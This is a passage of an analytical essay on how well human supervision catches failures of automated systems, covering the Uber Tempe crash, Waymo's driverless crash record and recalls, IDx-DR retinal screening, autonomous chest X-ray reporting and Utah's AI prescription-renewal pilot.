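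The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had broken the company's rules, but the NTSB also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. In the research that the NTSB reviewed, people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rarer. Studies had found complacency in air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, among other settings.

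Drivers of ordinary cars have the same problem. The NTSB had already found that inattention and overreliance on Level 2 systems contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

The Tempe records also contain a small piece of evidence about takeover time, the delay between a request to take control and the driver's response. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. At 45 miles per hour, the car covers about 60 metres in that time. If the system had alerted her when it first detected Herzberg, she would have had 3.5 seconds to start braking, which might just have been enough. The actual alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

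A single response does not establish how drivers generally behave, but the comparison shows why faster reactions would not solve the whole problem. A car can request help early only if it detects the need early. In Tempe, the system had detected an object but had not determined that the car was about to hit a person. In failures like this, the supervisor has to notice the danger without a warning.

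### When supervision works

Supervision is easiest when the supervisor has time to act. A radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary and ask a colleague about it. The people who corrected Luo and colleagues' robots could intervene in time when the robot was inserting a memory card, but not when it was flipping an object in a pan. For a car in traffic, the available time depends on the car's speed and on how far ahead the hazard becomes visible, so driving more slowly gives the supervisor more time and shortens the braking distance.

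The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the system. Suppose an AI misses 20 of every 100 cancers and a radiologist working alone would miss 25. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 5. If the radiologist always accepts the AI's answer, together they miss 20, and the second check adds nothing. A hospital can keep the radiologist's judgment independent by having them decide before seeing the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains how ScreenTrustCAD did this in one of its comparisons. Two radiologists read each image without knowing the AI's result, and any image that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This found more cancers than the standard procedure. Errors can still be related when readers work independently, because a tumour hidden by dense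 tissue is hard for everyone to see.

Failures must also be common enough to keep the supervisor's attention. Robot trainers see failures constantly at first, and by the time they have nothing to do, training is nearly over. Test drivers, by contrast, wait longer for a failure as the car improves. In tasks like cancer screening, sorting can help by concentrating the likely cancers in a smaller set of images. However, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an image when cancers are more common in the images they read.

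These conditions are hardest to meet when the standard is strictest. A system that fails once in a million hours gives its supervisor almost no practice, and the failures that remain may be ones that people also find difficult. Supervision can greatly improve a poor system, but it helps much less when the system is already close to a strict standard.

### Better interfaces and more staff

One reply is that companies should improve bad supervision instead of giving it up. Uber's safety arrangements before the crash were poor. About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could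 interfere.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the problems. That is reasonable given their design, but there is little evidence of how well they worked. Testing resumed only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, where even an inattentive operator would have been less likely to cause a death.

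Adding supervisors helps only up to a point. Two supervisors who each miss 10 per cent of failures would together miss 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated, and catching 99.999 per cent would take five. In a car, the real benefit would be smaller because they would have the same view and each might assume that someone else was watching.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that two popular interface features, explanations of the AI's answer and displays of its confidence, made no significant difference to the combined performance of humans and AI. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled doctors who had been taught about AI. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people should feel accountable for their own decisions, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

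Dividing the work differently looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned some parts of a task to the AI and others to people in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone, but with so few experiments the difference could easily be due to chance. MASAI provides much stronger evidence. Its procedure used the AI's scores to decide which cases warranted a second radiologist, and it found more cancers with far less reading. This supports improving supervision by moving people to the cases where they add most, rather than by showing them more information about every case.

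In emergencies, an automatic safeguard may do better than a person. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash with the factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. But the braking system would have been active even while the operator was looking at her phone. Uber later changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking system and its own driving system could run together, which shows that it didn't have to choose between them.

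Evidence that supervision works badly does not by itself justify removing the supervisor. The car in Tempe would still have hit Herzberg with nobody in the driver's seat. A company needs evidence that the system meets the standard alone before it removes the supervisor, or evidence of what the supervisor adds if it keeps one. When failures are rare, measuring the share that a supervisor catches may take years, but checking the supervisor's attention is much quicker. Uber's cameras had been recording where its operators looked, and a few hours of video could have shown that the operator in Tempe was not watching the road.

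## The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat to supervise. Its cars are classed as Level 4 automation and use software that relies heavily on machine learning. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles this way, the largest published record of a learned system driving alone. They had far fewer crashes than human drivers, but they kept making two kinds of dangerous mistake after Waymo installed fixes for them.

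### What the test drivers had prevented

Before a company removes its test drivers, it needs to know what would have happened without them. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (California DMV, 2026) gives the state's yearly figures on test miles and on incidents in which a safety driver took control. But a count of takeovers is not enough to show what would have happened, because drivers sometimes take over when the car would have driven safely without them.

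In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall and colleagues (2020) simulated what the cars would have done if test drivers had not taken over, and checked whether any contact would have resulted. The cars covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, all but 65,000 of them with a test driver. They had 18 actual contacts, and the simulations added another 29. By this estimate, the system alone would have had 47 contacts, more than twice the actual number, and the drivers prevented about 62 per cent of them.

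The estimate depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and it covers mostly minor events. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe injuries. By Waymo's current benchmark, average human drivers in Phoenix have about one crash with a serious injury per 10 million miles, so they would probably have had none in 6.1 million miles either.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

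On its safety page, Waymo reports 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows below were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.

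| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

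The exact percentage is uncertain because there were only three serious crashes. If the human figure is right, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent, which leaves little doubt that the cars did better than the average driver. Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

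In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, a team led by Waymo researchers, published a peer-reviewed version of the comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer serious crashes. By December 2025 Waymo was claiming 91 per cent fewer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The software may have improved, but with so few serious crashes the rise could also be due to chance. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives better evidence of improvement, because the newspaper analysed federal data on crashes in general and found that Waymo's rate per million miles was falling.

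### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because Waymo had few freeway miles to compare. They give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. For injuries, they also add unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. They don't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

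The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A taxi fleet's crash rate covers only its own vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

Waymo's choice is correct, but no plausible change in the counting rules removes its advantage over human drivers. Dividing the human figure by 1.8, the average number of vehicles in a crash, lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 68 per cent. Removing the correction for unreported crashes instead lowers it to about 74 per cent. With both changes, the reduction is still about 53 per cent for injury crashes and about 91 per cent for serious crashes, which never had the correction for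 unreported crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's assessment of its own safety is open to the objection that it isn't independent, but the crash counts come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo also publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR mentions two outside analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The count of serious injuries is less reliable, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. If ten of the unknown cases were serious crashes, Waymo's advantage would fall to about 78 per cent.

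Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. The human figures include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles drunk drivers cover. It also cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 per cent fewer than all cars. This addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, says that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than people do.

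Driving conditions may also differ in ways the benchmark doesn't account for. Waymo can adjust for location but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its taxis sometimes drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures can't show how the cars would perform in a city like Minneapolis.

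Some criticism rests on raw crash counts. *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the truck drivers' magazine Land Line, reports that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. This count is not adjusted for the miles each company drove, so it mostly reflects that Waymo is much bigger than its competitors.

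Those competitors have no comparable record. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driverless taxi, the Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin. One day of service is too short to judge how safe a taxi service is.

Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case and a set of acceptance criteria. It treats the crash record as a later check on whether this process works, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

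### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. NHTSA estimated the US death rate in 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. By the earlier calculation of test lengths, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. It would need 275 million at the 2013 rate, which Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's total of 271 million miles is between the two.

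But the fleet has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Wilkins (2025) notes in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Waymo had yet to cause a death. This is consistent with the January death because the benchmark counts every crash regardless of fault. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three crashes can have been fatal, leaving aside those of unknown severity.

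| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate of 1.20 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 525 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 646 million |

Average drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over the same distance. If Waymo had only one, that is a good sign, but a fleet as deadly as average drivers would have one or none about 16 per cent of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate counts deaths on all roads, including rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's figures count its vehicles in crashes on city streets.

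Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their own system in place of the drivers involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system wouldn't repeat human mistakes, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal mistakes that the system makes and people rarely do.

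The 271 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Waymo acknowledges that it pools them because splitting the data would leave too little for statistics. NHTSA put the fleet's driving in 2025 at about 2 million miles a week, so a version in wide use for seven weeks would cover about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about 21 per 100 million miles, nearly 18 times the human rate. One version used for about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025 turned out to have a serious fault that had caused no crashes.

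### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how a software update caused its cars to sometimes pass stopped school buses. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, released on 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car.

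The fault came from how the older feature and the new predictions interacted in one unusual situation. Nobody had changed the older feature, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A test of the new predictions alone might have shown an improvement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new release |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
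| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

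Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal school bus passings, one of them while a student was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the November update had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers". But according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, two weeks after the fix had reached every car. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Wilkins reports that Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

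On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant's mistake led to the same result. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a query to the assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This matches the kind of supervisor error described earlier, in which a person turns a good decision into a failure. An update to the car's driving rules wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

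Five cars with human drivers also passed that bus. Waymo's cars may stop for school buses more often than human drivers do, but to show it, the company would need to report how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed, with the same figures for human drivers. This would be practical, because about 3,000 encounters without a violation are enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

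When NHTSA opened its inquiry, known as a recall query, in November 2026, it said that a majority of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The fix therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, around four-fifths of them would have come after the fix, even allowing for school holidays. "A majority" could mean four-fifths, or it could mean only slightly more than half, in which case the rate fell substantially.

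Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have had no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes helped. However, citations undercount violations. The first known case, for example, didn't lead to one.

### Closed freeway lanes

The other failure occurred on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it informed its cars about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight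 to avoiding other hazards.

Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the highway by itself.

Waymo stopped freeway trips again on 19 May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to an amendment that NHTSA received in July, the fix included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight than other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also planned better for known closures and enabled remote assistants to do more to help a car that had entered a closure. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

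The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondary account of Waymo's next recall filing, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the best-known incidents happened on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day, when another tried to get past a traffic break. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

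California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the incidents had occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too, and filed a recall on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

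There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are not enough to determine whether the June software lowered the rate, because the fleet had grown and the number of closures the cars encountered is unknown. The rate was still too high for the regulator.

Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision or injury, but this is limited reassurance. Even if the incidents had been independent, that record would be compatible with a 24 per cent chance of a collision in each. They were not independent, because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same closure. That is how seven cars could make it in one day, whereas a human driver who misreads cones usually does so alone.

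### Who corrected the cars

Nobody was in the driver's seat in any of these cases, but people corrected the system at every other stage. Waymo's engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote the fix. The Field Safety Committee decided to install it outside the normal schedule, and twice restricted freeway driving. The Safety Board decided on the recalls. The school-bus recall changed nothing in the cars, because Waymo had finished installing the software more than three weeks before filing.

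Outsiders also played a part. A television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a car driving around a school bus, and Austin's school district reported violations to NHTSA, which demanded information and later questioned the fix. Only California's DMV overruled Waymo, by keeping it off freeways after the company's own restrictions had failed. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which restored human supervision for that one driving condition.

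Remote assistants are the staff closest to the driving. They give a car information or advice in response to its requests, but don't steer it. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely, and that an outside audit found its arrangements in line with industry practice. Assistants also deal with the aftermath of crashes. The NTSB reports that a Waymo struck a child at less than 17 miles per hour near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and that an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

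This help can run short when many cars need it at once. CBS News mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. The cut, in December 2025, knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation, and that a sudden rise in requests had delayed the answers. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds and each car normally asks once an hour. One assistant can serve at most 120 cars. If a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour, the assistant can serve only 12, and the others wait in the road.

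The crash figures cover all driverless miles, and the cars benefited from all this help. The figures therefore can't show how the cars would have performed if Waymo had deployed them in 2020 and left them unchanged, or if the software had approved its own updates.

### What the average leaves out

Waymo's cars have mishandled flooded roads and police traffic control as well as school buses and closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The second recall of November 2026 followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A car stopped when an officer signalled, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then drove into the path of another vehicle.

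Hogan thinks such cases are unavoidable, because driving is partly social and companies will have to solve each unusual situation as it arises. He may be right that nobody can list them all in advance. But closed lanes and school buses are common, and Waymo had already encountered them when its cars failed again.

None of this contradicts the figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. That figure leaves out freeways, so driving into a closed freeway lane can't affect it. It also counts only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone counts the same as one that waits. Even if a car had killed a road worker, and Waymo had included freeways without changing anything else, serious crashes would have risen from three to four and the reduction would have fallen from 95 to 93 per cent.

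The DMV judged freeways separately and banned the cars there, although their average record across all roads would not have justified a ban. It let them keep driving on ordinary streets, where their record is good.

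## The record of medical systems that act without a clinician

Makers of medical software that acts alone usually limit its scope from the start, whereas California kept Waymo's cars off freeways in response to their failures there. The medical software answers one question about one group of patients and refers anyone it can't assess to a clinician.

The FDA authorised the first diagnostic system of this kind, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic's ordinary staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software uses the images to determine in seconds whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret them. The device is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

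### Thresholds fixed before the trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial that led to the authorisation. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. A specialist reading centre provided the correct answers, using wider photographs and detailed scans of the retina. The company had discussed the thresholds of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity with the FDA beforehand. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

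Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software found 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent, both above the thresholds.

The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below 85. To pass its formal test, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is above 85 per cent, a trial with the same detection rate would need about 730 patients with the disease. A minimum performance standard should therefore state whether it applies to the best estimate or to the lower confidence limit.

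Working alone, the software missed one case in eight, but it found 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was under threat, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same standard.

A second test on the same day would catch few of the missed cases, because the device rarely changes its answer. In another study, it gave the same answer 99.6 per cent of the time across different operators and cameras, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary. A test a year later helps mainly because the disease may be easier to see by then.

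### Patients without a result

The software gives no diagnosis when the photographs are too poor. Of the 852 patients who had a result from the reading centre, 33 got no diagnosis from the software for this reason, and ten of them had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues left all 33 out of the main results. A recalculation from the raw counts shows that the device's accuracy depends on what happens to these patients next.

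| What happens to the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Sent home as if healthy | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Referred to a specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

If clinics sent these patients home, sensitivity would fall below the 85 per cent threshold. The device's instructions therefore require staff to retest them immediately or refer them. The reading centre gave no result for another 40 patients. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

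The company gave the FDA a protocol that specifies which changes to the algorithm are large enough to need a new submission. It submitted an updated version in 2021, and the FDA cleared it based on software and usability tests, without new clinical data, according to Innolitics. The device has therefore developed as a series of fixed versions.

### The same device in a diabetes hospital

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable results from 875 inpatients tested at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not photograph 10.5 per cent of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1 per cent. More than a third therefore got no diagnosis, compared with 4 per cent in the American trial.

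Much of the gap comes from how staff took the photographs. In the American trial, they could retake poor images and then widen the pupils with eye drops, which about a quarter of patients needed. The German researchers allowed neither, because they wanted to test screening without medical intervention. The German patients were also in hospital, and many already had damaged eyes.

The operator's skill also mattered. The proportion of one medical student's images that were rejected fell from 47 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19 per cent after a break of more than six months. The device needs no doctor to interpret the images, but it does need an operator who has practised recently with the camera.

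Among the patients it graded, IDx-DR agreed with an ophthalmologist's examination on the exact severity in 54.2 per cent of cases. It rated the disease as worse in 41.0 per cent and milder in 4.8 per cent. Some of the overestimates may be cases that the ophthalmologists missed, because direct examination did poorly in the studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. But when ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, the software still gave the higher grade in 43.6 per cent of cases. Hunfeld and colleagues say that overestimates don't endanger patients. That is true of the patient concerned, but needless referrals take up appointments that other patients need.

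Results also depend on the standard used to grade the disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which the device's sensitivity ranged from 79 to 91 per cent across standards. There is less evidence from poorer countries. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* tested a different device at an outpatient department in Liberia, but few patients had disease serious enough to refer, so its estimate of sensitivity is imprecise.

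### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software for chest X-rays acts alone only when it finds nothing wrong. Oxipit says its product ChestLink reports X-rays as normal when it is highly certain and leaves the rest to radiologists. The company estimates that this covers 15 to 40 per cent of daily reporting.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such software in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The percentages and ratios below come from the counts they give for five of those studies. The Danish study is *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues.

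| Study | X-rays | Called normal | Abnormal X-rays missed | Wrong "normal" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1 in 13 |
| Korean health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 140 |
| Visa applicants in the UAE | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Indian healthcare sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moscow screening | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,100 |

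The last two columns can give opposite impressions of the same software. In India, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one "normal" report in 1,000 was wrong because only about 3 X-rays in 1,000 were abnormal. In Denmark, where most of the X-rays were abnormal, the software missed fewer than 1 per cent of the abnormal ones, but one "normal" report in 13 was wrong. If a standard limited only wrong "normal" reports, the Indian system would pass and the Danish one would fail.

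The Moscow figures look best, but they probably overstate the software's accuracy. In that study, Vasilev and colleagues appear to have counted every X-ray that the software passed on as a correctly detected abnormality. That would mean 45 per cent of people at a routine screening had abnormal X-rays, whereas their own review gives a usual range of 1 to 20 per cent. If the true share was in that range, the same 290 misses would be between 0.3 and 5 per cent of abnormal X-rays.

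The evidence is too weak to support the general conclusion by Vasilev and colleagues that such systems are ready for clinical practice. They rate five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias and found only one large study under real working conditions.

How the software compares with radiologists depends on how readily it calls an X-ray normal. RSNA (2024) reports that one product had an equal or lower rate of critical misses than radiologists. But HCPLive, describing the same study, gives critical miss rates of 2.2 per cent for the software and 1.1 per cent for radiologists. Both reports can be right if they refer to different settings, because the software misses less when it calls fewer X-rays normal. Its mistakes were often more serious for the patient than those of radiologists. Louis Plesner, who led the study, suggests that this is because radiologists know why the patient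 came in, and he concludes that the software has to be more sensitive than they are.

UK hospitals can't yet use software to report chest X-rays on its own, because the law requires a person to sign each report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They also point out that a correct "normal" result can mislead, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a more detailed scan even if the X-ray shows nothing abnormal.

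Removing the radiologist also removes the usual way of finding mistakes, which is to compare one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. Suppose a hospital's software issues 100 normal reports a day and radiologists re-read five of those X-rays. To show at 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one report in 1,000 is wrong, they would need 3,000 re-readings without an error, which would take 600 days. Re-reading more X-rays each day would shorten this period but save less of the radiologists' time.

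### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The software questions the patient online, reviews past prescriptions and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It passes uncertain cases to doctors. The trial covers about 190 drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. State and federal laws don't allow software to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

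Doctors check the software's decisions before it acts alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, but *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says they review the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one case per drug.

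In May, the state published results for the first five months. The figures per 100 requests below are calculated from percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| Software's decision | Requests | Doctors agreed | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | 28 | 19 | 9 |

About 25 requests in 100 therefore needed a doctor's attention. The software referred three-quarters of them to a doctor, but would have renewed the other six by itself. Those six make up 9 per cent of its renewals, a far higher rate of disagreement with doctors than the company's earlier tests suggested. Doctronic had told regulators that its software matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, but others could involve a drug that the patient should no longer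 take.

These results come from a small sample, and the doctors who reviewed the cases work for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review, and that doctors were still checking every decision at that stage. So the trial had not yet produced evidence about the software acting alone.

A review of 250 cases also can't show that the system meets a strict standard. Even if doctors agreed with all 250 decisions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. The rule needs a maximum number of disagreements too, because at the present rate doctors would object to 22 or 23 of every 250 renewals.

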